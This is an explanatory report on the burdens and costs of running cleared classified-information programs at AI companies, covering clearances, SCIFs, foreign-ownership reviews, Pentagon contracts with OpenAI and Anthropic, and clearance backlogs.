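# Running cleared security programs inside AI companies: burdens and risks

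## What a cleared program is and why an AI company would have one

A cleared program is the people, rooms, computer systems and procedures that a company maintains so that it may hold classified information, which the US government marks Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Aircraft makers and shipyards have run such programs for decades. AI companies, which are new to this, need cleared programs because they now sell models to defence and intelligence agencies, test those models for dangerous information about weapons, and receive government warnings about foreign spies.

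The rules for protecting classified information are public. Most of them are in one federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, which security staff call the NISPOM (National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual). The government wrote it with defence contractors in mind, and an AI company that wants classified work has to follow the same rules.

### Levels, compartments and nuclear secrets

The three levels rank information by the harm a leak would do. *Acronyms and Definitions*, the NISPOM's glossary in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations), defines information as Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. For Secret the damage has to be "serious", and for Top Secret "exceptionally grave". In each case the official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage.

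Only a government official with written authority can originally classify information, so a company cannot classify its own trade secrets, even if a foreign government wants them. Under the eCFR's *Classification*, something a company originates outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the company had already received and the government at least partly owns it, controls it or had it made. The weights of a commercial AI model (the billions of numbers that training produces, and what a thief would most want to copy) normally meet neither condition. A cleared program therefore protects the government's secrets but does not necessarily protect the company's own.

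Some classified information carries restrictions beyond those of its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes, such as a report that would reveal which foreign official supplied the information. SCI is a set of separate compartments, not a fourth level above Top Secret as people often assume, and a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to any of them. The Director of National Intelligence runs the system that controls access.

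A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear secrets, which it calls Restricted Data. The term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and on the use of that material to produce energy. The Department of Energy alone sets the rules for handling Restricted Data, which never becomes public automatically with age. The department also grants its own clearances, L and Q. An L clearance gives access only to Confidential Restricted Data. To read Secret weapons data, a company's employee generally needs a Q, which requires the same deeper investigation as a Top Secret clearance.

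Restricted Data is also the exception to the principle that only the government's own information can become classified, since the Energy Department may classify nuclear data that private people generated on their own. This matters to an AI company that asks its own model hard questions about bomb design, because a good enough answer could, in principle, be Restricted Data even if no official ever wrote it down or showed it to anyone at the company.

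Controlled unclassified information ranks below all of this. It is information that the government creates or holds, or that a company holds on the government's behalf, and that a law, regulation or policy allows an agency to protect. It requires safeguards but no clearance. The definition excludes material that a company keeps in its own systems and that never came from the government, so here too the company is responsible for protecting its own research.

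To read a classified document, a person needs both the right clearance and a need-to-know, which means that someone who lawfully holds the information has decided that the person requires it for a task essential to a classified contract or program. A Top Secret clearance for one Pentagon contract therefore does not entitle an engineer to see the files of another, or intelligence about hackers who may be attacking the engineer's own employer.

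### Approving the company and the person

Every cleared program requires two kinds of government decision. A facility clearance is the decision that a company, meaning the organisation rather than its building, may have access to classified information up to a stated level. A personnel clearance is the decision, after a background investigation, that a particular person may have such access. Nobody at the company may see classified information until the company has its facility clearance. Each person who will see it then needs a personnel clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need-to-know.

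The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* lists the conditions a company must meet. It must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful business. It must also have three cleared officials: a senior manager with ultimate authority over the facility's operations, a facility security officer who runs the program day to day, and an official responsible for insider threats. At a young company, the senior manager may well be the chief executive, who then also has to go through a background investigation. The government also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). If it finds any that matters, the company must offset it with measures that range from a board resolution shutting out a small shareholder to handing a foreign owner's votes to cleared US citizens.

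A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and can do so only when the company needs access to classified information to bid for or take part in a contract. A cleared defence contractor that builds an AI company's model into its own product could be the sponsor. Access is granted to meet a government need, and a company's wish to be ready for classified work does not count as one.

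Under the eCFR's *Determination of eligibility for access to classified information for contractor employees*, the company submits clearance requests for individuals, and only for its own employees and consultants who need access to work on a classified contract. It must keep the number to the minimum and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". An AI company therefore cannot clear its whole security team in case a warning arrives one day, or every engineer who might have to repair a model on a classified network. It ends up with a cleared cadre, a small group who hold clearances and know a given secret, among a much larger number of uncleared engineers who build and run the systems.

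A cleared company is not allowed to use its facility clearance in advertising, but it can advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance. This is probably one reason job adverts are among the better public evidence of these programs.

### The contract form and the secure room

Under the eCFR's *Security classification requirements and guidance*, the agency must attach a contract security classification specification to a classified contract. The Pentagon's version is a form called DD 254, which must identify the specific elements of information that need protection. The form also determines much of the program's size. According to the Department of Defense's *Instructions for Completing DD Form 254* (2018), the contracting office enters the level of facility clearance the work requires and, separately, the highest level of classified material the company will store on its premises. The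 form also lists the places of work, and classified work may happen only there. If the company has no clearance, the contracting office (or the main contractor, for a subcontract) must start the sponsorship.

A facility clearance makes a company eligible for access to classified information, but the government approves storage of that information separately, and the storage level can be listed as "None". The lightest possible program therefore has no secure room, and its staff read classified material at a government site or at another cleared contractor's site.

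SCI is harder to accommodate. *ICD 703*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires anyone who processes, stores, uses or discusses SCI to follow a second directive, ICD 705. ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ODNI, 2010), governs SCIFs, the rooms or buildings that the government accredits for this purpose. It sets uniform physical and technical requirements for every SCIF in the intelligence community, partly so that one agency can use a room that another has accredited. SIA (2026), a trade association for the security industry, points to several revisions since 2010 and argues that firms must now modernise their facilities because China and Russia have become much better at intercepting communications. SIA's members sell the equipment and would benefit from that spending, but a company planning a SCIF should still budget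 for later upgrades.

### What the rest of the company may see

Uncleared engineers do most of an AI company's work, so the usefulness of classified information often depends on what the cleared staff can pass on to them. The usual solution is a sanitised version, rewritten without the secret parts so that uncleared people may read it. The government must agree that the new text reveals nothing classified. Under the classification rules, anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information has produced more classified information and must mark it accordingly. Contractors also cannot declassify information themselves, even when the automatic declassification date on a document has passed.

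A company that thinks the government has classified something needlessly may challenge the decision, but it must keep protecting the information in the meantime. If it has no written answer after 60 days, it may ask its overseeing agency for help. If it still has none after 120 days, it may appeal, but AI companies can release a new model in less time than that.

Carelessly sharing classified information leads to spillage, which is when the information ends up on a system not approved to hold it. An employee can cause a spillage by typing a remembered classified detail into the company's ordinary chat. Leaked documents remain classified even after newspapers print them, and a cleared contractor must notify its overseeing agency if an employee downloads one. This rule could become awkward for AI companies because they gather enormous quantities of text from the open web.

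### Three ways in

Secrets reach an AI company most directly through a contract to run models on classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it apply AI to national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By September 2026 it was using commercial frontier models on both classified and unclassified systems, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A model on a classified network receives classified questions and produces classified answers, and an engineer who investigates a failure there may see both.

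Vincent also reports that the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's demand for contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the move of classified work to other vendors was about 90% complete. A facility clearance depends on a continuing government need, so a company that loses its classified customers can also lose its clearance.

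Safety testing can involve another kind of classified information. A company may want to know whether its model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, but the people best able to judge the model's answers know real weapon designs, which are Restricted Data. An uncleared tester can compare the answers with textbooks but may miss an ordinary-looking detail that supplies a missing step. The company needs either staff who are allowed to read the government's test material or government experts who run the tests and return the results with classified information removed. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, is the documented case.

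Tests for other dangers may also be kept secret. The White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models by its deadline of 1 August 2026, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). If the tests stay secret, a company could need cleared people just to find out which ones its model failed.

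The remaining route is threat intelligence, which is information about who attacks, how and why, and helps a company decide what defences it needs. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 directed the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies and told agencies to guard the models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) declared in December that it was working with the labs against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The agency was rebutting reports that it was slowing the technology down, so its statement is weak evidence of how much intelligence reaches the companies.

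The sponsorship rules are a poor fit for sharing threat intelligence, because a company that only needs a warning is not performing a classified contract. The NISPOM partly addresses this by letting the Department of Homeland Security clear people at critical infrastructure companies and share classified cyber information with them. The department also takes over most of a facility security officer's duties. But its approval is not a facility clearance and does not let the company store classified material. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that ODNI collect intelligence on AI risks and build dedicated channels to send industry timely warnings at suitable classification levels.

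A more ambitious proposal is for the government to use classified intelligence to set AI companies' security requirements. How much security is adequate depends on the attacker. A RAND framework for protecting AI research insights, for instance, matches five levels of security to five levels of adversary capacity, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to bring AI systems up to the highest level in a related scale. Intelligence agencies may know things about a foreign service's current capacity that no public framework can include, such as a working attack on a component that every lab uses. They could then require the labs to isolate or replace that component. But the agencies do not know each company's systems, and engineers who receive only the instruction cannot tell whether the attack applies to their design, whether a cheaper fix would stop it, or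 whether their change has worked. Someone who understands the systems therefore has to read the intelligence behind the requirement. That person needs a clearance, probably a SCIF to read in, and a lawful way to tell uncleared colleagues what to build.

The documented cases help us assess how much work a cleared program adds for an AI company and how much it slows the company down, including delays for people who never see classified information. They also help us assess whether the program makes the company more or less secure. Good intelligence should help a company defend itself, but holding classified information and having employees who are known to have access to it may also give a foreign intelligence service more reasons to attack.

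## Building the program: secure rooms, approvals and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both advertised for security staff to set up and run their cleared programs. The adverts describe the intended duties in enough detail to show most of the work involved, but they don't show whether either company filled the posts, finished its secure rooms or passed an inspection.

### The jobs

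Anthropic began looking for a facility security officer in late 2024. Copies of its advert, *Facility Security Officer (FSO)*, remain on job boards. The role partly supported the company's work with government agencies to test whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The officer would design and support SCIFs and their alarms, process clearance requests, track every classified document, brief staff before foreign travel and investigate security violations. Candidates needed 20 to 25 years of experience in cybersecurity or government security, a current Top Secret clearance with SCI access, and a willingness to take polygraph tests. The salary was $340,000 to $400,000.

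In a later version of its *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* job listing, Anthropic asked for only ten years' experience and offered $220,000 to $340,000. Few people may have met the original description, or the company may have decided the job was smaller than it first thought.

In 2026 Anthropic advertised for someone to work alongside its facility security officer, mainly on clearance casework. Anthropic's *Personnel Security Management Specialist* (also a job-board copy) describes the post as "the second hire on the industrial security team since the program's inception". Unless contractors or staff from other teams were helping, one person had until then handled the facility clearance, the personnel clearances, the contract forms and compliance for both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A company cannot keep a facility clearance without a facility security officer, so the officer's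 resignation could have put the whole program at risk. The new hire was to be the officer's backup.

OpenAI planned a larger program. OpenAI's *Head of Industrial Security* (2025), a job posting that an investor in the company reposted on its own job board, describes a role running the program across San Francisco, Washington and New York and directing the design, accreditation and operation of several SCIFs. Besides protecting the government's secrets, the head would make sure that OpenAI heard promptly from the government about potential threats and that the information reached the right teams securely.

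Two adverts on OpenAI's careers site describe the more junior work. The first, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, is named after two kinds of contractor security officer, one for SCI and one for special access programs, which limit access more tightly than their classification level alone would. The recruit would help with construction and accreditation, support government inspections and an insider-threat program, and manage communications security, meaning the encryption equipment and keys that protect classified messages. The second, *Personnel Security Specialist*, covers processing clearances, visits, briefings and departures. OpenAI warned applicants to expect a "high-volume operational queue", which suggests that it was planning for a fairly large cleared staff.

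Both companies hoped AI would reduce the paperwork. Anthropic wanted its recruit to automate clearance work with Claude "wherever possible", but said government constraints would keep much of it manual.

### Getting the facility clearance

Once a company has a sponsor, the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) usually handles the clearance. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts DCSA's share of US classified contracts at 90 to 95%.

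The company gives DCSA its ownership records, a list of its directors and senior managers, a signed security agreement and a certificate about foreign interests. DCSA reviews these while investigators look into the backgrounds of the three officials who must be cleared before the company can be. Official figures don't reliably show how long the officials' clearances take, since GAO found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed from fiscal 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete.

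Other directors can usually remain uncleared if the board formally excludes them from classified information. This saves time but weakens the board's oversight. An excluded director may vote on whether the company should take classified work without being able to learn what the work is. That could be a significant loss at an AI company whose board is supposed to oversee safety.

### Foreign investors

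The review of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is likely to be the hardest part for a company that has raised money around the world. DCSA checks whether a foreign interest could use its position to access classified information or disrupt classified work. On Standard Form 328, the company must disclose any foreign holder of 5% or more of a class of its shares, along with foreign directors, debts to foreign lenders and substantial foreign revenue. A company with no large foreign shareholder may therefore still have foreign ties to disclose.

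A foreign stake does not disqualify a company, but the remedy becomes more intrusive as the foreign investor's power grows. If a foreign sovereign wealth fund buys 6% of an AI company and gets no board seat, a board resolution that acknowledges the stake and shuts the fund out of classified matters may be enough. If the fund can appoint a director, the company will probably need a security control agreement, which puts cleared US citizens with no other ties to the company on its board to oversee classified work.

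A company controlled by a foreign investor has two main options. Under a special security agreement, the investor keeps a say in running the business, but the company generally can't see Top Secret information, SCI or Restricted Data unless the government decides that access serves the national interest. These are the categories an AI company would most want for threat intelligence and nuclear testing. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, cleared US citizens exercise the investor's votes and the investor gives up nearly all say in the business, which few investors who paid for influence over a leading AI company would welcome.

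The company must also report relevant changes after it gets its clearance, so a new funding round can reopen the FOCI review. The people negotiating the round need to talk to the facility security officer before they offer anyone a board seat.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its initial public offering, describes the company's ownership structure. A company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, will generally elect a majority of the board through a separate class of shares. Another class, which has no votes except where the law requires them, belongs mainly to "strategic business partners".

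Under this structure, an outside investor, foreign or American, could buy a large block of the public shares without gaining control of the board. That should make foreign shareholdings easier to offset. But a partner with no votes can still have leverage if the company depends on it for computing power or revenue, and non-voting shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Once the shares trade publicly, the company also may not know who many of its shareholders are, because they hold their shares through brokers.

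The filing also covers Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which an appeals court decision in September left unresolved. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, drop them or demand extra contractual protections. Some of those customers could be defence contractors, whose classified work would also help to justify Anthropic's facility clearance.

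### Designing, building and accrediting the room

Before a company can build a SCIF, an agency must agree that it needs one. The company then works out a design with the agency's accrediting official, who will decide whether the finished room meets the standard, and writes a plan for keeping the site secure during construction. If the company starts building before the official has agreed to the design, it may have to redo some of the work, such as tearing down a misplaced wall.

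The technical specifications that accompany ICD 705, the intelligence directive on SCIFs, are mostly about keeping people out and keeping sound and signals in. The outer walls run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, so that nobody can climb over them through the space above the ceiling tiles. Large air ducts need bars. Normally, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but should not be able to understand it. Sensors detect intruders when the room is empty, and the company must arrange for someone to respond to the alarm within a set time.

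Computers and cables also give off faint electromagnetic signals, which a spy with the right equipment may be able to read from outside. TEMPEST is the government's name for protection against this. A government-certified specialist advises on what each site needs, which might be wall foil, filters on the power lines or more distance between pieces of equipment. According to Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price*, TEMPEST measures and citizenship rules that limit who may work on the building can each add significantly to cost and schedule. Adamo builds SCIFs, so it benefits when customers budget generously, but a company can check both points with its accrediting official.

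Doors that block sound and radio waves are heavy. Adamo Security's *What Issues do SCIFs Face in Relation to ADA Compliance?* notes that SCIF entrance doors take more force to open than the five-pound maximum in US disability rules. GAO found inaccessible doors and workspaces in SCIFs, and recommended better guidance on how agencies should evaluate medical devices and assistive technology such as screen readers. An employee with a hearing aid or an insulin pump may therefore need an agency's approval before working in a SCIF.

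When the builders finish, the company documents the room on a form called the Fixed Facility Checklist, which appears in OpenAI's adverts. The accrediting official inspects the room against the checklist and then accredits the SCIF, usually for particular kinds of information and work.

Building a classified facility and getting it accredited is slow. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm Plante Moran, says this can take up to "several years". The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* calls a small company's own facility a "multiyear endeavor". Neither is an official measurement, and the federation was arguing for a change in the law. A rich company can hire better builders than a small one, but it still has to wait for the same government officials.

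### Working without the cloud or a laptop

Even after the room is accredited, the government must separately authorise each computer system that will process classified information. It first checks how the system controls users, records their actions and connects to anything else. Significant changes to the system may require a new review. Software engineers at an AI company are used to changing things every day, and OpenAI acknowledges the problem in job adverts for someone who can balance the "agile nature of our business" against government timelines.

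The secure room is an awkward place for engineers to work. Phones, smart watches and ordinary laptops normally stay outside, and the classified computers do not connect to the internet. An engineer inside cannot search the company's code, message a colleague on the company's chat or run a quick experiment on its usual cloud servers. If she reads about an attack on a particular piece of data-centre software, she may have to leave the room, check the company's records for the vulnerable version without revealing why, remember what she found and go back in.

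The company could bring copies of its tools into the SCIF, but it would have to get them approved and keep them up to date. Large models are harder to bring in because they run on more chips than a small secure room can power and cool. The SCIF in an AI company's office is therefore more likely to hold people and terminals, while the models run on an approved classified network elsewhere.

Cleared work also conflicts with working from home. Anthropic expects most staff to be in an office at least a quarter of the time, and OpenAI asked its personnel security specialist to come in three days a week, or more when classified programs require it. Engineers who need a SCIF have to work on site, which gives OpenAI a good reason to want secure rooms in more than one city, though each additional room needs its own accreditation and someone to look after it.

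### Inspections

Once the program is running, the government is supposed to check on it regularly. GAO found that DCSA did less than 40% of its required inspections of contractor facilities. In fiscal 2025, DCSA completed over 4,600 security reviews with about 470 staff and documented 815 violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities. The Pentagon now plans to change its rules so that the timing of reviews depends more on risk, and its full response to the staff shortage is due by the end of September 2027.

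Fewer inspections mean less disruption for an AI company, but a bad practice can also persist longer before an outsider notices it. A young program with one or two security staff needs that outside check more than an old defence contractor with a large department. The companies' own audits therefore matter more, and both Anthropic and OpenAI advertised for people to run them.

Companies without a secure room may get even less attention. In 2019 DCSA began setting up a separate centre for contractors whose staff see classified material only at other sites. In all 12 focus groups that GAO held with DCSA's regional staff, participants said the centre had too few people, did little to reduce risk and left industry dissatisfied.

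### A worked example

Suppose an AI company builds a 2,000-square-foot SCIF in an office it already rents and hires three security staff: a program head, an officer to run the SCIF and a specialist to handle clearance casework.

Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction*, a trade-press article, puts the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. DoD's (2026) pricing guide for military buildings adds 9% for planning and design and 5% for construction contingencies when estimating replacement costs. Its construction prices exclude cybersecurity and the installation of intrusion detection, so a SCIF budget based on ordinary building prices will leave out some of the security a SCIF needs.

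The table applies the two DoD percentages to the trade-press price, on the assumption that the price doesn't already include them. The salaries come from OpenAI's three adverts and exclude equity. The full cost of the room is counted in the first year.

| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Construction, 2,000 square feet | $700,000 | $2,000,000 | Area Development; unofficial |
| Design and contingency | $101,150 | $289,000 | Percentages from DoD |
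| Salaries for three people | $576,500 | $775,000 | Adverts from OpenAI |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | $172,950 | $232,500 | Assumption: 30% of salaries |
| Alarm installation and classified computers | $300,000 | $300,000 | Assumption |
| Rent | $160,000 | $160,000 | Assumption: $80 per square foot |
| **Total** | **$2,010,600** | **$3,756,500** | |

The company could not save much by building a smaller room. Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a vendor, says a SCIF of any size needs a soundproof door, an access control system, an alarm and a project manager, so a 900-square-foot room costs more than half as much as an 1,800-square-foot one. The vendor also says that fitting out an existing building, as the company does in this example, is typically the cheapest option.

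The schedule depends more on assumptions. The assumed times are six months for the facility clearance, four for the agency's agreement and the design, eight for construction, three for inspection and accreditation, and three for approval of the computers. The total is 24 months, which is optimistic compared with Plante Moran's "several years". The company could save time by designing the room while it waits for the facility clearance, but if it didn't get the clearance, it would have paid for a design it couldn't use.

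On this schedule, the builders are two months into their work at the end of the first year, so part of the construction cost falls in the second. Another year of salaries, benefits and rent brings the total to between $2.9 million and $4.9 million before anyone stores an SCI document in the room. Each further month of delay costs about $76,000 to $97,000.

Anthropic and OpenAI can easily afford this. The delay is a bigger problem, because an AI company may release several generations of models in two years, and a warning about an attack on this year's systems could be useless by the time the room opens. The example also leaves out the hours that engineers and executives spend on forms, briefings and trips to the SCIF. If many employees hold clearances, that time could become the main expense.

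### Sharing someone else's room

A company that cannot wait can try to use an existing SCIF. Plante Moran describes a growing market in rentable SCIFs, including commercial suites and underused federal rooms. It presents renting as a way for firms to win classified work, which requires a SCIF, before they have the work to justify building their own. Federal News Network's *WeWork model for SCIFs could increase small business participation* reports a similar suggestion to let small businesses use underused SCIFs and to set up new ones in buildings that the government's property agency manages.

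Demand for shared secure rooms seems high. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey of more than 800 companies, of which 44% ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. Congress expressed support for shared rooms in defence legislation for fiscal 2018 and again in intelligence legislation for fiscal 2022, but the federation found "little measurable progress". It blames the government's practice of approving commercial facilities for individual customers and contracts. Although the physical standard is uniform, when one agency has accredited a room, a second agency must still agree to its use. The federation proposes a pilot program in which the Pentagon would simplify these agreements and set rules for connecting shared rooms to classified networks.

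Shared rooms would suit an AI company that mainly needs to read classified material. A few security engineers could visit one each month for a threat briefing, and the company would avoid most of the construction bill. Shared rooms would work less well if engineers had to investigate a failing model every day, since the room might be across town, booked by another firm or not connected to the right network. The company would also still need its own facility clearance, cleared staff and security officer, which in the example cost $750,000 to $1 million a year in pay and benefits alone. A large lab may do best to use a shared SCIF temporarily while it builds its own.

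## OpenAI's cleared staff on Pentagon networks

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI said its terms were safer than Anthropic's, partly because cleared OpenAI staff would stay involved. That safeguard depends heavily on a few people, who must judge secret uses of a product that mostly uncleared colleagues build and repair.

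### What OpenAI agreed to

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), titled with the Pentagon's new name, lists three uses that OpenAI rules out: mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract is looser than this list. It lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", and it bans using them to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. On 2 March the company announced an added ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement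 to use the models.

The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI operates the safety systems around the models and can update those systems itself. They include classifiers, which are programs that screen for forbidden uses. OpenAI also promised that cleared engineers would work alongside the military, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".

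OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) points out that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making systems too, although they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. Someone therefore has to monitor the model. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many people will do this, whether they will read individual requests, or whether any of them could stop a use that looked like a breach.

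The job has probably grown. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that OpenAI and seven others later signed agreements covering both of the Pentagon's classified cloud levels. The higher level handles Top Secret information, so a reviewer with only a Secret clearance could not review the model's use there.

### What the reviewers have to do

Suppose a classifier flags a series of requests from a military planning office. A cleared engineer opens the log on a classified terminal and sees that the model was ranking possible targets. To decide whether this breaks the contract, she needs to know whether a person checks the ranking before anyone acts on it, and which Pentagon policy applies to the weapon. The log may contain neither, in which case she has to ask the planners and perhaps a lawyer, who also needs a clearance and a need-to-know.

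Often the problem will be an ordinary fault. For example, the classifier might block every request that mentions a secret project because the project's code name is also slang for a drug. If a cleared employee asks the uncleared engineers who maintain the classifier to make an exception for that word, she discloses the code name. Instead, she can invent a similar case with a harmless word and send it to them once the government agrees that it reveals nothing. They fix the invented case, and she tests the new version on the classified network. If it doesn't work, she may be able to tell them only that it failed.

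OpenAI could retrain the classifier inside the classified network, using the real requests. But models sometimes memorise their training data, so the new version might contain secrets and have to stay on that network. The company would then have two classifiers, one of which most of its safety researchers could not inspect. Microsoft handled a similar problem by having cleared escorts enter commands for engineers who lacked approval, but this created other difficulties.

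The Pentagon also has some control over what the reviewers see. It could decide that OpenAI's staff need to know how often the classifier makes mistakes but not what the requests were about. It could put its most sensitive operations in a special access program and brief nobody from the company. OpenAI says it will be able to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which will be difficult if the Pentagon controls access to the evidence.

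### Who can join the cleared cadre

Only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance, so a green card is not enough. The NISPOM has one narrow exception, the limited access authorization, for a foreigner with rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs and that no clearable citizen can readily supply. It covers information only up to Secret and excludes intelligence information, Restricted Data and anything the government has not agreed to release to the person's home country. With this authorization, a Canadian safety researcher might help repair a logistics model on a Secret network, but she could not review an intelligence analyst's requests.

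An eligible employee fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers against official records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview the applicant and people who know her. Officials then weigh the findings, a stage called adjudication. Marijuana use and foreign ties don't automatically disqualify an applicant, but both can count against her. Marijuana use can count even if it was legal under state law, which may matter more for an AI company in San Francisco than for a shipyard. A researcher who immigrated and became a citizen may have parents or savings abroad that a foreign government could use to pressure her.

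Until recently, investigators periodically rechecked each cleared person's background. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that DCSA stopped offering most of these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. Under continuous vetting, automated record checks now run all the time, and an alert can start a new inquiry. ClearanceJobs, a jobs and news site for cleared workers, reports that about 984,000 contractor staff are in the system. Contractors complained to DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. An employee with an open alert can often keep her current job but not move to a new contract or special access program. In a cleared team of ten, one such case might leave nobody free to take on the new work.

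Cleared staff must also report foreign travel, including holidays, and close, continuing relationships with foreigners. Ordinary dealings with a foreign colleague do not count, but living with one or becoming close friends can. Many people at an AI lab have close friends among their foreign colleagues, so reporting could take researchers and the facility security officer a good deal of time.

### The wait for a clearance

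ClearanceJobs puts the average wait for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance at 243 days in mid-2026, with 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A first Secret clearance averages 197 days. The figures published in March were lower, at 227 and 156 days, but ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) notes that they covered only the fastest 90% of cases. The increase therefore doesn't show whether, or by how much, the process has slowed.

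Government-wide figures look better. The Performance Accountability Council reports about 150 days in early 2026 for the fastest 90% of cases in the highest risk tier, which includes Top Secret posts, but that is still twice its target. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that these figures mix contractors with civil servants and a very large number of military recruits. An AI company should therefore plan around the contractor average and expect some of its people to wait much longer.

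The backlog is growing again after a long decline. Overbaugh (2026) told Congress in *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* that DCSA's investigation caseload was at a record low of about 100,000 in January, when he was running the agency. By the quarter that ended in June it was 121,000, which the Performance Accountability Council calls "concerning".

DCSA hopes AI will speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and bring them to a human. The human receives a package of evidence to review and approve, according to *Pentagon clearance agency outlines a narrower but important AI role* (Developments Today). The "months to hours" claim applies only to parts of the process. If AI cut the investigation time to zero and the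 other stages stayed the same, an average Top Secret case would still take 146 days.

The larger savings would have to come from adjudication, which depends more on judgement. A lawyer at the law firm Tully Rinckey doubts that AI can recognise mitigating circumstances, such as an applicant having used marijuana while living somewhere it was legal. He also warns that inaccurate results could slow the process.

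### Foreign staff and the June 2026 order

AI companies do not publish how many of their researchers are US citizens, and the best recent figures measure where researchers were born or educated instead. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that in July 2023 roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are naturalised citizens or Americans who studied abroad, so the share who cannot hold a clearance is smaller.

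Just Security also cites a MacroPolo tracker, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their undergraduate degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These researchers work all over the world, so the figure is better evidence of who US labs might hire than of who they already employ.

In June 2026 the government briefly barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using two of the company's own models. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to let foreigners inside the United States use them, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. An official told Axios that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards. Reuters, which saw the letter, reports that Lutnick cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia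 or other countries of concern. This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Anthropic confirmed that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the order covered foreign nationals on its staff. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

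The shutdown is weak evidence that Anthropic depends on foreign staff, since the company would have had to cut off its customers even if every employee were American. The industry's reaction is stronger evidence. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI meant hiring the best people from anywhere, according to a report by The Information summarised in The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees from frontier models across the industry, and Just Security recounts that the companies' objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. Companies always want to hire freely, but they would have had less reason to fight the ban if it had affected only a few dozen employees.

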